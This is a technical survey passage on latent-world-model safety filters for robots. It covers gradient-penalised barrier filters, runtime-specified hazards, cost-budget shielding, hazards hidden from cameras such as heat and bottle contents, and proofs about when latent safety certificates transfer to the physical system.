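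where $L_V$ and $L_\ell$ are the steepest slopes of the value and the margin. The paper concludes that a smooth value requires a smooth margin. The inequality supports only the converse, that a smooth margin is enough, because it is an upper bound. Its condition is also strict: at $\gamma=0.99$, $L_f$ must be below about 1.01.

Adding a gradient penalty during training gives a smoother margin from the same safe-or-failed labels. The penalty pushes the slope of $\ell$ towards a fixed value along straight lines between safe and failed latents. In a simulated car task, this cut the largest change in margin between successive steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate.

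The second problem is that the value network usually trains on the backup policy's own actions. If the backup policy never grasps the bag, the network learns little about how safe different grasps are, but a barrier filter has to compare those grasps. The new method therefore takes half of the training rollouts from a task policy. Without this mixture, the filter produced erratic movements on the real arm and let it spill sweets in 20% of trials.

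The main hardware test used a task policy that sometimes grasped the bag badly, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching rule | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter without gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter with gradient penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only the last one helped the arm complete its task, by steering the task policy towards a safe grasp. Even with that filter, the arm succeeded in only 40% of trials from the third starting position, partly because the filter pushed it into positions the task policy had not been trained on. Sixty trials without a spill are consistent with a spill rate of up to about 5% in these setups, and Nakamura and colleagues state that the learned components rule out a formal guarantee.

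To find a correction, the filter samples up to 7,600 candidate actions, which takes about 10 milliseconds because the value network scores them directly. Using the world model instead to predict the next latent for each candidate exhausted the GPU memory at 50 candidates.

### Choosing the hazard at runtime

Each of these filters learns a single definition of failure during training, but a robot that sweeps a table may have to keep objects out of one area today and another tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the outcome to avoid. The filter encodes the image as $z_c$ and counts a latent $z$ as a failure if $z$ is too similar to $z_c$. During training, any stored image can serve as $z_c$, so a single value network $V(z;z_c)$ learns to handle many constraints.

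Similarity between raw latents doesn't match what a user means by similar, so Agrawal and colleagues use labelled positions to train a small additional network that maps latents to a space where similarity reflects the distance between objects. In the car task, a filter without this network classified 48% of unsafe states as safe. The filter with the network misclassified 8%, and a latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle misclassified 4%. The backup policies of these last two filters kept the car safe from 92% and 91% of the starting states, respectively.

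Conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold from pairs of images that the user considers similar. The similarity of a new such pair exceeds the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so this calibration limits missed failures, whereas UNISafe's calibration limits false alarms. The guarantee covers only the comparison of two images, but the filter applies the same threshold to the value network, whose errors Agrawal and colleagues assume to be small.

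AnySafe compares its method with three fixed filters, each trained for a different forbidden area, on a real robot arm that sweeps sweets across a table. When the user's image showed a forbidden area between two of these, AnySafe's filter detected the danger and none of the fixed filters did. The method has only been shown to work with constraint images like those in the world model's training data.

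### Shielding against a cost budget

Some requirements allow a limited amount of harm, such as at most five minor collisions per episode. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, build a latent shield for such a budget. Their agents adapt to a new task from the history of their own actions, rewards and costs, without any further training. The shield encodes this history as a latent $Z$, and several critics estimate how much further cost an action will lead to. It takes the highest estimate, $\hat Q(Z,a)$, and compares it with the remaining budget $B$:

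$$b(Z,B,a)=B-\hat Q(Z,a).$$

If the remaining budget minus the predicted cost, $b$, is negative, the agent would probably exceed its budget. The default version multiplies the weight of such an action by $e^{b}$ instead of blocking it. With a remaining budget of 3 and a predicted cost of 5, $b$ is −2 and the action keeps about 14% of its weight.

The theorem describes what happens to the margin after one step. Let $b_t$ be the margin of the action taken at time $t$, and $b^*_{t+1}$ the largest margin among the candidate actions at the next step. Then

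$$b^*_{t+1}\ \ge\ b_t-\Delta_t-L_Q\,\varepsilon_{\text{pred}}.$$

The term $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the critic underestimated the actual cost plus the predicted future cost. The last term allows for error in predicting the next latent, where $\varepsilon_{\text{pred}}$ bounds that error and $L_Q$ bounds how fast the critic changes with the latent. The proof subtracts the actual cost from the budget and then accounts for these two errors.

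Kwon and colleagues call this a conditional statement and not a closed-loop guarantee, because the shield can still pick an action with a negative margin. Even if the agent always took the candidate with the largest margin, an error of 0.05 per step could add up to 5 over 100 steps, a total equal to the largest budget in two of their five tasks. The theorem also assumes bounds on the prediction error and on the critic's slope that nobody has proved for the trained networks.

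The shielded agent outperformed the same agent without the shield in most tasks. In a simulated walking task, the average cost per episode fell from 1.34 to 0.34 and the return rose from 248 to 324. In two navigation tasks, the shielded agents had higher costs at first, but their costs fell below those of the unshielded agents after one or two episodes. In *HalfCheetah*, a simulated running task, the cost fell by 81%, but the return fell by 39%. This task had the largest errors in predicting the next latent, which Kwon and colleagues consider a plausible reason for the excessive caution. Across a range of budgets, average costs exceeded the budget mainly when it was close to zero, the setting most like a classical shield's requirement that no violation ever happens.

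## Heat and other hazards that the camera does not show

The robot arm that lifted an open bag of sweets sometimes spilled one or two even with its safety filter running. Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of this to the cameras, which could not show where the sweets were inside the bag. In a worse failure, neither the wrist camera nor the front camera showed the bag's open end.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested latent shields on hazards chosen because a camera can't show them. They distinguish estimation gaps from prediction gaps. In an estimation gap, the current observation does not reveal the dangerous quantity, such as the temperature of a pan. In a prediction gap, the failure is obvious once it happens, but the earlier observations don't show that it is coming. The hidden sweets are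 a prediction gap, because a camera shows the spill but not what leads to it.

### Three tasks and two kinds of shield

| Task | Failure | What the colour camera misses | Extra sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle in a hot region | it overheats | heat, until the vehicle leaves the region | infrared camera |
| Robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hot plate | the wax gets too hot | most of the temperature change | infrared camera |
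| Robot arm pouring rice | rice spills | whether the opaque bottle contains rice | touch sensor |

For the two heat tasks, Kim and colleagues trained a safety critic and a backup policy inside a Dreamer-style world model, as in the earlier latent filters. The threshold for switching to the backup policy was again 0.3 on the real arm.

The rice task uses model-predictive shielding, which checks a plan just before the robot carries it out. The task policy proposes 16 actions, which take about one second. The world model predicts eight frames covering that second, and a classifier estimates the probability of a spill in each frame. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the arm carries out the first eight actions and the policy plans again. Otherwise the arm stops.

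This shield does not need a learned value function, but it predicts only a second ahead, and its fallback is to freeze, which would not help if the bottle were already tilted and rice were running out. Its classifier has one advantage over those in the earlier filters because it was trained on the world model's imagined frames, the same kind of input it classifies during a run.

### Avoiding the sight of failure

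The simulated vehicle starts inside the hot region, cool and standing still, and has time to drive out before it overheats. In the colour image, a burnt vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the region.

The filter learned to accelerate out of the region when it had both colour and infrared images, but it learned to stay there when it had only colour images, and the vehicle overheated. Kim and colleagues describe the second behaviour on their project page, *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, as avoiding the sight of failure instead of preventing failure.

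The training method explains this result. Suppose 30% of the recorded vehicles looked burnt when they drove out of the region. A model that can't infer the heat predicts that leaving will end in visible failure 30% of the time. With margins of 1 for safe and −1 for failed, leaving is worth about $0.7-0.3=0.4$. Staying is worth 1, because no recording shows a burnt vehicle inside the region. The backup policy therefore stays, and the critic detects no danger while the vehicle overheats.

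### How much a single image reveals

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues measure the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$. This is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. They train a simple linear classifier $q$ on the encoder's output and use the bound

$$\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\mathbb E[-\ln q(Y\mid X)]}{H(Y)},$$

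where the entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image. A score of 0 means that the classifier learned nothing from the image, and a score of 1 means that it predicts every label with certainty.

Accuracy can hide the difference. If 10% of images are unsafe, a classifier that calls every image safe is right 90% of the time. A classifier that assigns each image a 10% chance of being unsafe has an average loss of 0.325 nats, exactly $H(Y)$, so it scores 0. In the simulated task the measures were:

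| Sensor | Mutual-information score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.182 | 86% | 74% |
| Infrared | 0.909 | 98% | 97% |
| Both | 0.903 | 98% | 98% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images. The mutual-information score separates the sensors far more clearly than either kind of accuracy. On the real wax, colour images scored about 0.15. Infrared has an unfair advantage in that task because Kim and colleagues used the infrared images to assign the safety labels.

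The score is a lower bound, so a low value can also mean that the linear classifier was too simple to find the information. In the table, for example, both sensors together score slightly less than infrared alone, although adding a sensor can't remove information.

### How well the model predicts failures

A latent also includes information from earlier images, so the shield may still work even if the score for single images is poor. Kim and colleagues therefore give the world model five steps of a held-out recording and check whether the classifier labels the present state correctly. To measure the prediction gap, they have the model predict the next 16 steps from the recorded actions alone, then compare the predicted labels with the true ones. On the real arm, one step is a third of a second, so the model gets less than two seconds of history and predicts about five seconds ahead.

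They summarise the results with an $F_1$ score, which combines two rates: how many of the states called safe really are safe, and how many of the safe states the model recognises. The last two columns follow from their error counts:

| Task and sensors | $F_1$, present | $F_1$, predicted | Safe states predicted unsafe | Unsafe states predicted safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, colour | 0.914 | 0.927 | 12% | 4% |
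| Vehicle, colour and infrared | 0.981 | 0.967 | 5% | 4% |
| Wax, colour | 0.921 | 0.899 | 16% | 19% |
| Wax, colour and infrared | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.4% | 20% |

The high $F_1$ scores are a poor guide to safety. Only about 10% of the wax data is unsafe, so a model that labelled every state safe would score 0.946, more than the colour-only model. Both wax models also missed about a fifth of future failures, which the score does not reflect. Infrared images greatly reduced false alarms in the predictions, but not missed failures.

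False alarms can also be dangerous if they affect the actions that would avoid a failure. In one recording, the arm lifts the wax off the heat, which is safe. The colour-only model predicted the lift correctly but labelled the result a failure. A backup policy trained on such predictions learns that lifting doesn't help.

The test also can't show how errors affect a trained policy, because it measures averages over recorded behaviour. The colour-only model missed few failures in the vehicle recordings, but the filter trained in that model learned to keep the vehicle in the hot region, where the failure never becomes visible.

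### Extra sensors during training

The obvious solution to an estimation gap is to give the robot an infrared camera. If equipping every robot is too expensive, the designer can use the camera only during training. Kim and colleagues did this with a third wax model, whose encoder receives only colour images but whose decoder must reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images.

Training the model to reconstruct infrared images can't add information to the colour images, whose mutual-information score stayed at 0.15, but it changes what the model learns from them. A safety label only marks a frame as safe or unsafe, while an infrared image shows how hot each part of the scene is. To reconstruct the infrared image, the latent has to encode anything that helps to estimate the temperature, such as whether the arm has lifted the pan.

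Kim and colleagues used 140 recordings for training and 40 for evaluation. The third model's $F_1$ scores, 0.955 for the present state and 0.943 for predictions, were between those of the other two wax models. The published error counts for its predictions imply that 16% of the test data was unsafe, but every other row for this task implies 10%, so two columns are almost certainly swapped. If they are swapped back, the model raised false alarms for 9% of safe states, about half as many as the colour-only model, and missed 18% of failures.

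The effect on the real arm was much larger. The task policy held the pan over the hot plate, and the filter had to lift it in time. Each filter was tested in 20 runs. The colour-only filter lifted the pan in 3 runs. The filter trained with infrared but running on colour images lifted it in all 20, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The filter that also received infrared images during the run lifted the pan reliably too.

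These rates may count some of the colour-only classifier's runs as failures even though the wax was still safe when they ended. Each run ended with a safe lift or when the learned classifier reported a failure, and the colour-only classifier often reports failures that haven't happened.

The filter trained with infrared but running without it timed its interventions poorly. The wax counts as too hot above 0.75 on the infrared scale, and the filter with an infrared camera intervened just below that limit. The one without it intervened over a much wider range of temperatures, and usually earlier. It had learned that lifting makes the pan safer, but it couldn't detect when lifting was necessary. In a real kitchen, it would often stop the cooking too soon. The experiment doesn't measure this effect directly, because the task policy had no task to complete.

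*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of extra sensors during training. It trains a second world model on the true state, pulls the ordinary model's latents towards latents that include this information, and also gives the information to the critics. The policy still receives only ordinary observations. In simulated tasks, its agents were safer and earned more reward than those of earlier methods.

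Their theory is less convincing. They prove that an agent's best value is at least as high when calculated as if it could see the state as when it can't. They apply the same inequality to costs and conclude that agents without the extra information underestimate risk. But a safe agent tries to minimise costs, which reverses the inequality. In the corridor with an exit below K and a hole below L, a robot that knows its cell can always reach the exit, so its lowest possible risk is zero. A critic that calculated risk this way would output zero even for a robot that can't tell K from L and could fall into the hole.

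*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that extra information during training makes learning more efficient in several classes of POMDP. The proofs assume that this information is the exact state, so they do not cover information that is biased, delayed or incomplete. An infrared image is incomplete because it shows the surface of the wax but not its interior.

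### A more cautious threshold

An infrared camera can detect heat, but a camera can't show whether an opaque bottle contains rice. Suppose half of the bottles are full and a certain tilt spills rice only from a full one. Without a touch sensor, the best possible model gives every such tilt a spill probability of 0.5, so the shield permits all of these tilts if its threshold is above 0.5 and blocks them all if it is below. With a touch sensor, the model could give full bottles a probability near 1 and empty ones a probability near 0, and the shield would only have to block the tilt for full bottles.

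Kim and colleagues set each model's threshold by conformal calibration on 50 held-out recordings, with an error level of 0.12. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model that also used touch. The camera-only predictions are less informative about coming spills, so the shield has to stop the arm at a much weaker warning. The two thresholds cannot be compared directly as spill probabilities, because Kim and colleagues did not adjust the classifier's outputs to match actual spill frequencies.

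Kim and colleagues report that their remedies made the arm safer in both kitchen tasks but also more conservative. For the rice task, this trade-off is unavoidable without more information. Calibration can adjust the balance between spills and unnecessary stops, but it can't be used to distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. They tested both remedies only on the real arm; the simulation compares colour images alone with colour and infrared images together.

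### When a history of images can replace a belief

In principle, an agent that remembers its whole history needs no explicit belief. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) points out that the history contains the same information, and that reinforcement learning usually condenses it by stacking recent frames or training a recurrent network. This can work for a shield only if the history contains the relevant evidence, and it also depends on how far back that evidence is.

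Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, define an error for each case. Let $b$ be the true belief given the whole history, and $b_L$ the belief calculated from a uniform starting point and only the last $L$ steps. The two errors are

$$\varepsilon_{\text{decode}}=\mathbb E\big[1-\max_s b(s)\big],\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{contract}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_s|b(s)-b_L(s)|\Big].$$

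The decodability error is large if the state is uncertain even given the whole history. The contraction error is large if the recent frames leave out something important from earlier ones.

The wax can have a large contraction error and almost no decodability error. If the wax starts cold and the hot plate always heats at the same rate, the time on the plate determines the temperature. However, the last two seconds of video look much the same after one minute as after five. A recurrent network could in principle track the elapsed time, but in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the filter's training started each imagined rollout from a random five-step segment, which usually does not include the start of heating.

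The rice bottle is the opposite case. If half the bottles are full and the robot never sees anyone fill them, the decodability error is 0.5 no matter how many images the robot remembers. One frame gives the same belief as a thousand, so the contraction error is zero. An explicit belief would not reveal whether a bottle is full, but it would record that the bottle could be full or empty, so a belief-support shield would block the tilt. If two situations produce the same images but need different actions, no shield that relies on those images alone can be right in both.

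Short histories work well when each image nearly identifies the state. Song and colleagues prove that if an image does so except with probability $\delta<1/8$, then with $S$ states

$$\varepsilon_{\text{contract}}\le 2\sqrt S\,(8\delta)^{L/2}.$$

With 16 states and $\delta=0.01$, five frames lower this bound to about 0.014. For hidden heat, $\delta$ is close to 1, so the bound is useless.

Random dynamics also limit how much memory can help. In the same model, Song and colleagues show that the decodability error shrinks over time if the dynamics are deterministic, but may not if they are random. A hot plate whose power fluctuates would cause this problem, because the time on the plate would no longer determine the temperature.

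Even when the observation history contains the evidence, the network has to learn to remember it. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) reports that, during training, the memory of recurrent agents came to contain more information about the belief over variables relevant to good control, and less about the belief over irrelevant ones. Remembering how long a pan has been on the heat does little to help a world model reconstruct colour images, but it does help a model that must also reconstruct infrared images. A designer could also track the wax's temperature explicitly, using a timer and bounds on the heating rate, and have the shield lift the pan before the upper estimate reaches the limit.

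## When a latent certificate holds for the physical system

A latent filter calculates safety from the latent, but the safety requirement applies to the physical system, such as the wax, the car or the robot arm. A proof about the latent can fail to hold for the physical system in two ways. The latent computed from real observations may not change as the model predicts, or it may lack information that affects safety, such as the heat that the colour cameras used by Kim and colleagues could not show. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a safety margin for prediction errors. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) adds a margin for missing information and shows that for some systems no margin is large enough.

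Both papers consider a physical state $x$, an encoder $E$ with latent $z=E(x)$, and a policy that chooses actions from the latent. Any filter that corrects these actions counts as part of the policy.

### A margin for prediction errors

Let $\phi$ be a barrier function on latents, so that the filter counts $z$ as safe if $\phi(z)\ge 0$. Under the policy, the latent model moves with velocity $f_z(z)$, and $\phi$ falls no faster than a rate $\alpha$ permits:

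$$\langle\nabla\phi(z),f_z(z)\rangle\ \ge\ -\alpha\,\phi(z).$$

Now suppose that the real latent's velocity differs from $f_z(z)$ by at most $\gamma$ in every state, and that the slope of $\phi$ is at most $L$. The model error can then lower $\phi$ by at most $L\gamma$ per unit of time, so on the real system

$$\frac{d}{dt}\phi(E(x))\ \ge\ -\alpha\,\phi(E(x))-L\gamma.$$

The right-hand side is zero when $\phi=-L\gamma/\alpha$, which gives the margin

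$$\sigma=\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

If $\phi$ drops to $-\sigma$, the policy raises it in the model at a rate of at least $\alpha\sigma=L\gamma$, which is enough to cancel the largest possible error. $\phi$ therefore never falls below $-\sigma$ in a run that starts with $\phi\ge-\sigma$. For discrete-time systems, the margin has the same form, with $\gamma$ as the largest error in the predicted next latent.

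Lutkus and colleagues illustrate this with two cars, whose positions and headings make up a state of six numbers. One car has to stay at least 4.5 units away from the other, which drives straight ahead. A hand-written encoder keeps the cars' relative position and the first car's heading. The latent model leaves out a disturbance that can push the first car at a speed of up to 1, so $\gamma=1$. The barrier is the distance between the cars minus a chosen limit, so its slope is 1. With $\alpha=2$ the margin is 0.5, so the filter enforces a distance of 5 instead of 4.5. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the cars together, the first car reached its goal and stayed at least 4.5 units away from the other.

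The theorem requires the largest error over all states the system can reach, which is harder to find for a learned model. In a second example, Lutkus and colleagues learned a two-dimensional latent for a cartpole and estimated a similar margin for stability. The formula gave 3.13, compared with 1.93 when they measured the effect of the error along simulated runs, so it was not very loose. But they estimated the constants on a grid of points, which they acknowledge does not rigorously verify the system.

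A margin can also extend a proof from a simple known model to a more complicated known system. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, model a quadrotor as a point that accelerates freely and design a barrier for that model. They then subtract a margin that grows with the mismatch between the quadrotor's state and the closest state of the simple model. Their proof treats the barrier inequality as true for every input, but a barrier function only ensures that some input satisfies it. A designer therefore still has to check that the quadrotor can always meet the filter's constraint.

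### Latents that mix safe and unsafe states

Keeping $\phi$ at or above $-\sigma$ protects the physical system only if every state whose latent satisfies $\phi\ge-\sigma$ is safe. Lutkus and colleagues make this a condition of their theorem by requiring all latents with $\phi\ge-\sigma$ to lie in the latent safe set, which they define as the set of latents to which no unsafe state maps.

The two-car example meets this condition because the cars' relative position determines whether they are too close. A single colour image of the wax may not meet it, because cold and overheated wax can look alike. If every image could show overheated wax, the latent safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from camera images to future work.

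A good prediction score does not rule out this problem. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares encoders by how much their safe and unsafe states overlap. It points out that an encoder can minimise its prediction loss while discarding every unstable mode of the system.

### A failure that no latent monitor can detect

Mootz and colleagues construct a small system that shows how bad this can be. It has two coordinates, and the encoder keeps only the first:

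$$\dot x_1=u,\qquad \dot x_2=b\,x_1-a\,x_2,\qquad z=x_1.$$

The true safety function is $h(x)=1-x_1-\ell x_2$ with $\ell>0$, and the system is safe while $h\ge 0$. The latent model $\dot z=u$ is exact, so $\gamma$ and the margin $\sigma$ are both zero. A designer who doesn't know about $x_2$ might choose the barrier $\phi(z)=1-z$.

Let $a=-1$ and $\ell=0.5$, let the policy always choose $u=0$, and start two runs at $x_1=0$. In one, $x_2$ starts at 0 and stays there, so $h=1$ forever. In the other, $x_2$ starts at 0.1 and grows as $0.1e^{t}$, so the safety value $h=1-0.05e^{t}$ becomes negative at about $t=3$ and keeps falling without limit. The latent is 0 in both runs, and the barrier stays at 1.

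No other barrier would work either. A certificate must satisfy $\phi(E(x))\le h(x)$ for every reachable state $x$. Here, $\phi(0)$ would have to be at most $1-0.05e^{t}$ for every $t$, which is impossible because that bound decreases without limit as $t$ grows.

Adding a monitor doesn't help if it receives only latents and actions. The two runs produce identical histories of both, so the monitor gives the same output for the safe run and the unsafe one, however much of the history it uses. This also applies to the disagreement score that Seo and colleagues use and to the comparison of predicted and inferred latents that Cao and Bansal use. A monitor with access to the raw sensor data could detect the failure only if those data contain some information about $x_2$.

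The same thing can happen with a cartpole. Mootz and colleagues consider an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but drops the cart's position and velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so a latent model can again be exact. They started two runs with the pole at the same angle. In one, the cart started at rest at the centre of the track, and in the other it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second. The latents were identical throughout, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds respectively.

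### Three conditions for the impossibility result

The construction combines three properties of the discarded coordinate:

- **Hidden:** $x_2$ never affects the latent.
- **Unstable:** $x_2$ grows on its own.
- **Unbounded harm:** among reachable states with the same latent, $h$ has no lower limit.

If $x_2$ affects the latent slightly, say through $\dot x_1=u+c\,x_2$, a monitor can calculate it as $x_2=(\dot z-u)/c$. The estimate is very sensitive to noise when $c$ is small. With $c=0.01$, an error of 0.01 in the measured velocity becomes an error of 1 in $x_2$. If instead $x_2$ is stable ($a>0$), it stays bounded as long as $x_1$ does.

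Limiting the harm also restores a certificate, even if $x_2$ remains hidden and unstable. Mootz and colleagues replace the safety function with

$$h(x)=1-x_1-\ell\tanh(x_2).$$

Since $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, the function $\phi'(z)=1-z-\ell$ never overstates safety. With $\ell=0.5$, a filter that keeps $z$ at or below 0.5 keeps the system safe however large $x_2$ becomes. The filter is conservative because the system is safe up to $z=1$ when $x_2$ is zero.

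A certificate can exist and still be useless. In the original system, a designer could cap the harm by replacing $h$ with $\max\{h,-1\}$, which leaves the set of safe states unchanged. The constant function $\phi=-1$ is then a certificate, but it classifies no latent as safe. A certificate is useful only if all the reachable states are safe for at least some latents.

The filter can also cause part of the state to diverge, even when it measures that part. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) studies barrier filters that protect one quantity and leave the rest of the system unconstrained, and gives conditions under which the whole state stays bounded. In Mootz and colleagues' example, by contrast, $x_2$ diverges without any action.

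### The fiber defect

When the harm has a limit, the next question is how much safety can vary among states that share a latent. For each reachable latent $z$, Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state $x_z$ in its fiber. The fiber defect is the largest drop in safety from this reference to any other reachable state in the same fiber:

$$D(z)=\sup_{x\in E^{-1}(z)\cap R}\big(h(x_z)-h(x)\big),$$

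where $R$ is the set of reachable states. Let $\bar D$ be the largest defect over all reachable latents. A fiber may contain physically very different states and still have a defect of zero, if all of them are equally safe.

The barrier must also not overstate the safety of the reference states, which means that $\phi(z)\le h(x_z)$ for every reachable latent. If this holds, $\bar D$ is finite and the run starts with $\phi\ge-\sigma$, then at all times

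$$h(x)\ \ge\ \phi(z)-D(z)\ \ge\ -(\sigma+\bar D).$$

The proof compares the state $x$ with its reference $x_z$. By the definition of the defect, $h(x)\ge h(x_z)-D(z)$. The condition on the barrier gives $h(x_z)\ge\phi(z)$, and the margin for prediction errors gives $\phi(z)\ge-\sigma$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The highest value that $\phi(z)-D(z)$ can take is the safety of the worst reachable state in the fiber, whichever state is the reference. Using the safest state as reference allows a higher barrier but makes the defect larger, while using the least safe state makes the defect zero but requires a lower barrier.

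### An example, and why the barrier must shift

Mootz and colleagues calculate the defect for their system with $b=1$, $\ell=0.5$ and no control input. The visible coordinate stays at 0.5, and the hidden one starts between −0.5 and 0.8. With $a=0.8$, the hidden coordinate moves towards $0.5/0.8=0.625$, so it never exceeds its highest starting value of 0.8. Taking $x_2=0$ as the reference, the defect is $0.5\cdot 0.8=0.4$. The barrier $\phi=1-z$ is 0.5, so true safety is at least $0.5-0.4=0.1$. This bound is tight because the run that starts at $x_2=0.8$ has a true safety of exactly 0.1 at the start.

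A smaller $a$ lets the hidden coordinate grow further, but the barrier's value doesn't change:

| $a$ | Upper limit of $x_2$ | Defect | Lower limit of true safety | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 or less | none | infinite | none | 0.5 |

At $a=0.25$ the hidden coordinate is stable and the defect is finite, but the system still becomes unsafe. Wax on a hot plate may behave like this, because heat loss limits its temperature but the limit can be above the safe level.

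The general bound, $h\ge-(\sigma+\bar D)$, is negative and so permits unsafe states. To guarantee safety, the filter has to enforce the stricter barrier

$$\psi(z)=\phi(z)-(\sigma+\bar D).$$

The margin for prediction errors then keeps $\psi\ge-\sigma$, or equivalently $\phi\ge\bar D$, and the transfer bound gives $h\ge\phi-\bar D\ge 0$. For example, if $a=0.8$ and $x_1$ is controllable, the filter would keep $z$ at or below 0.6. The hidden coordinate would still be at most 0.8, so true safety would be at least $1-0.6-0.4=0$.

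This shift can fail because the actuators may be too weak for the policy to satisfy the barrier inequality at the new boundary. It also fails if $\phi$ never reaches $\bar D$, since no latent then counts as safe. A new filter also changes which states the system can reach, so the designer has to check that $\bar D$ still covers them.

Finding the worst state in every fiber is difficult in a large system, so Mootz and colleagues prove a simpler bound for hidden coordinates that contract, meaning that any two hidden states with the same latent and action move towards each other at a rate of at least $a$. If the hidden part starts within a distance $V_0$ of zero and the visible part drives it with a strength of at most $\kappa$, it stays within $V_0+\kappa/a$ of zero, and the fiber is at most $2(V_0+\kappa/a)$ wide. Multiplying this width by the steepest slope of $h$ along the fiber gives an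 upper bound on the defect. In the example with $a=0.8$, the bound is $0.5\cdot 2\cdot(0.8+0.625)=1.425$, which is more than three times the true defect and too large to prove that the system is safe.

### A test for linear systems

For a linear system $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ with latent $z=Cx$ and safety function $h(x)=w^\top x+\text{const}$, there is a simple test for whether the encoder has discarded something critical:

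1. Find the directions that never affect the latent, either now or later. They form the subspace $N=\bigcap_k\ker(CA^k)$.
2. Within $N$, find the directions along which the system grows on its own.
3. Check whether $h$ changes along any of them.

If it doesn't, Mootz and colleagues call the safety function safety-detectable. The test uses only $A$, $C$ and $w$, so a designer can run it before training a policy or a barrier. The policy doesn't matter because two states that differ only along a hidden direction always receive the same action, so their difference evolves as if there were no control.

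In the two-coordinate system with $a<0$, the hidden direction $x_2$ grows and $h$ depends on it, so the test fails. If safety depended only on $x_1$, the system would pass even though $x_2$ diverges.

The test is exact if we also assume that the visible part of the state and the starting set are bounded, and that every hidden mode either grows or decays exponentially. If the system passes, the defect is finite for every barrier that satisfies the transfer theorem's conditions. A finite defect may still be too large to be useful, as in the example with $a=0.25$.

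If the system fails, no continuous certificate exists, provided that the starting set contains a small ball around a state from which $h$ stays bounded above. The proof compares the run from that state with two others that start slightly displaced in opposite directions along a growing hidden mode. All three runs have the same latents and actions. In one of the displaced runs, $h$ drops below its value in the middle run by an amount that grows without limit, while the latents stay in a bounded region. A continuous function of the latent has a lower bound on such a region, so it cannot stay below $h$.

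The test does not cover the borderline case of hidden quantities that drift without growing exponentially. For example, the pole-only encoder ignores the cart, which can roll away at constant speed. Mootz and colleagues showed that this encoder has no certificate by examining its fibers directly.

### Two kinds of cartpole encoder

To test whether the defect is informative for learned encoders, Mootz and colleagues trained two versions of a small network that compresses the cartpole's four state variables into two latents. Both learned to predict how the latents change and to imitate an expert controller. One version also had a safety readout, a training term that required a linear function of the latents to recover the cart's position. They trained each version 30 times on 40 recorded runs and let a policy based on each encoder control the cartpole. They excluded one encoder without the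 readout from the comparison because the cart left the track under its policy.

For each remaining encoder, they built a barrier from the best linear estimate of the cart's position and lowered it until it overstated safety at none of the recorded states. They estimated the defect in two ways and kept the larger value. One method compares recorded states that have nearly the same latent, and the other follows part of a fiber numerically towards less safe states. The bound is non-vacuous if the barrier's highest value exceeds $\sigma+\bar D$, so that at least some latents would count as safe. With $\alpha=4$, the results were:

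| | Plain encoder | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovering the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Estimated model error $\gamma$, mean | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated model error $\gamma$, range | 0.23–2.27 | 0.38–3.49 |
| Margin $\sigma$, mean | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Estimated defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Non-vacuous bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The two groups of encoders had overlapping model errors, and the average error was slightly higher in the group with the better bounds. The ranges of their defects did not overlap. In the plain encoders, the worst pairs of recorded states had almost the same latent, even though the cart was near the centre of the track in one state and about 1.5 metres away in the other.

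Model error still matters for an individual encoder. A smaller $\alpha$ increases $\sigma$. Of the 30 encoders with a safety readout, only 3 had a non-vacuous bound at $\alpha=1$, but all 30 did at $\alpha=8$. No plain encoder had one at any of the four rates tested.

The result of 0 out of 29 also depends on cautiously counting some differences in safety twice. Lowering the barrier already accounts for the differences among the recorded states, and subtracting the defect accounts for some of them again. Mootz and colleagues kept both because the recordings don't show how much safety varies in the rest of each fiber. The excluded encoder shows that a barrier built from recordings can miss unsafe states. The team built its barrier from the four runs that stayed on the track, and in the fifth the cart reached the edge while the barrier still had a value of 0.26.

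All 59 policies in the comparison kept the cart on the track, so the study does not show that a safety readout makes a controller safer. Mootz and colleagues also did not build a filter for the shifted barrier. Their estimates come from samples and can be too high or too low, so they cannot certify anything, though they can help a designer reject an encoder early.

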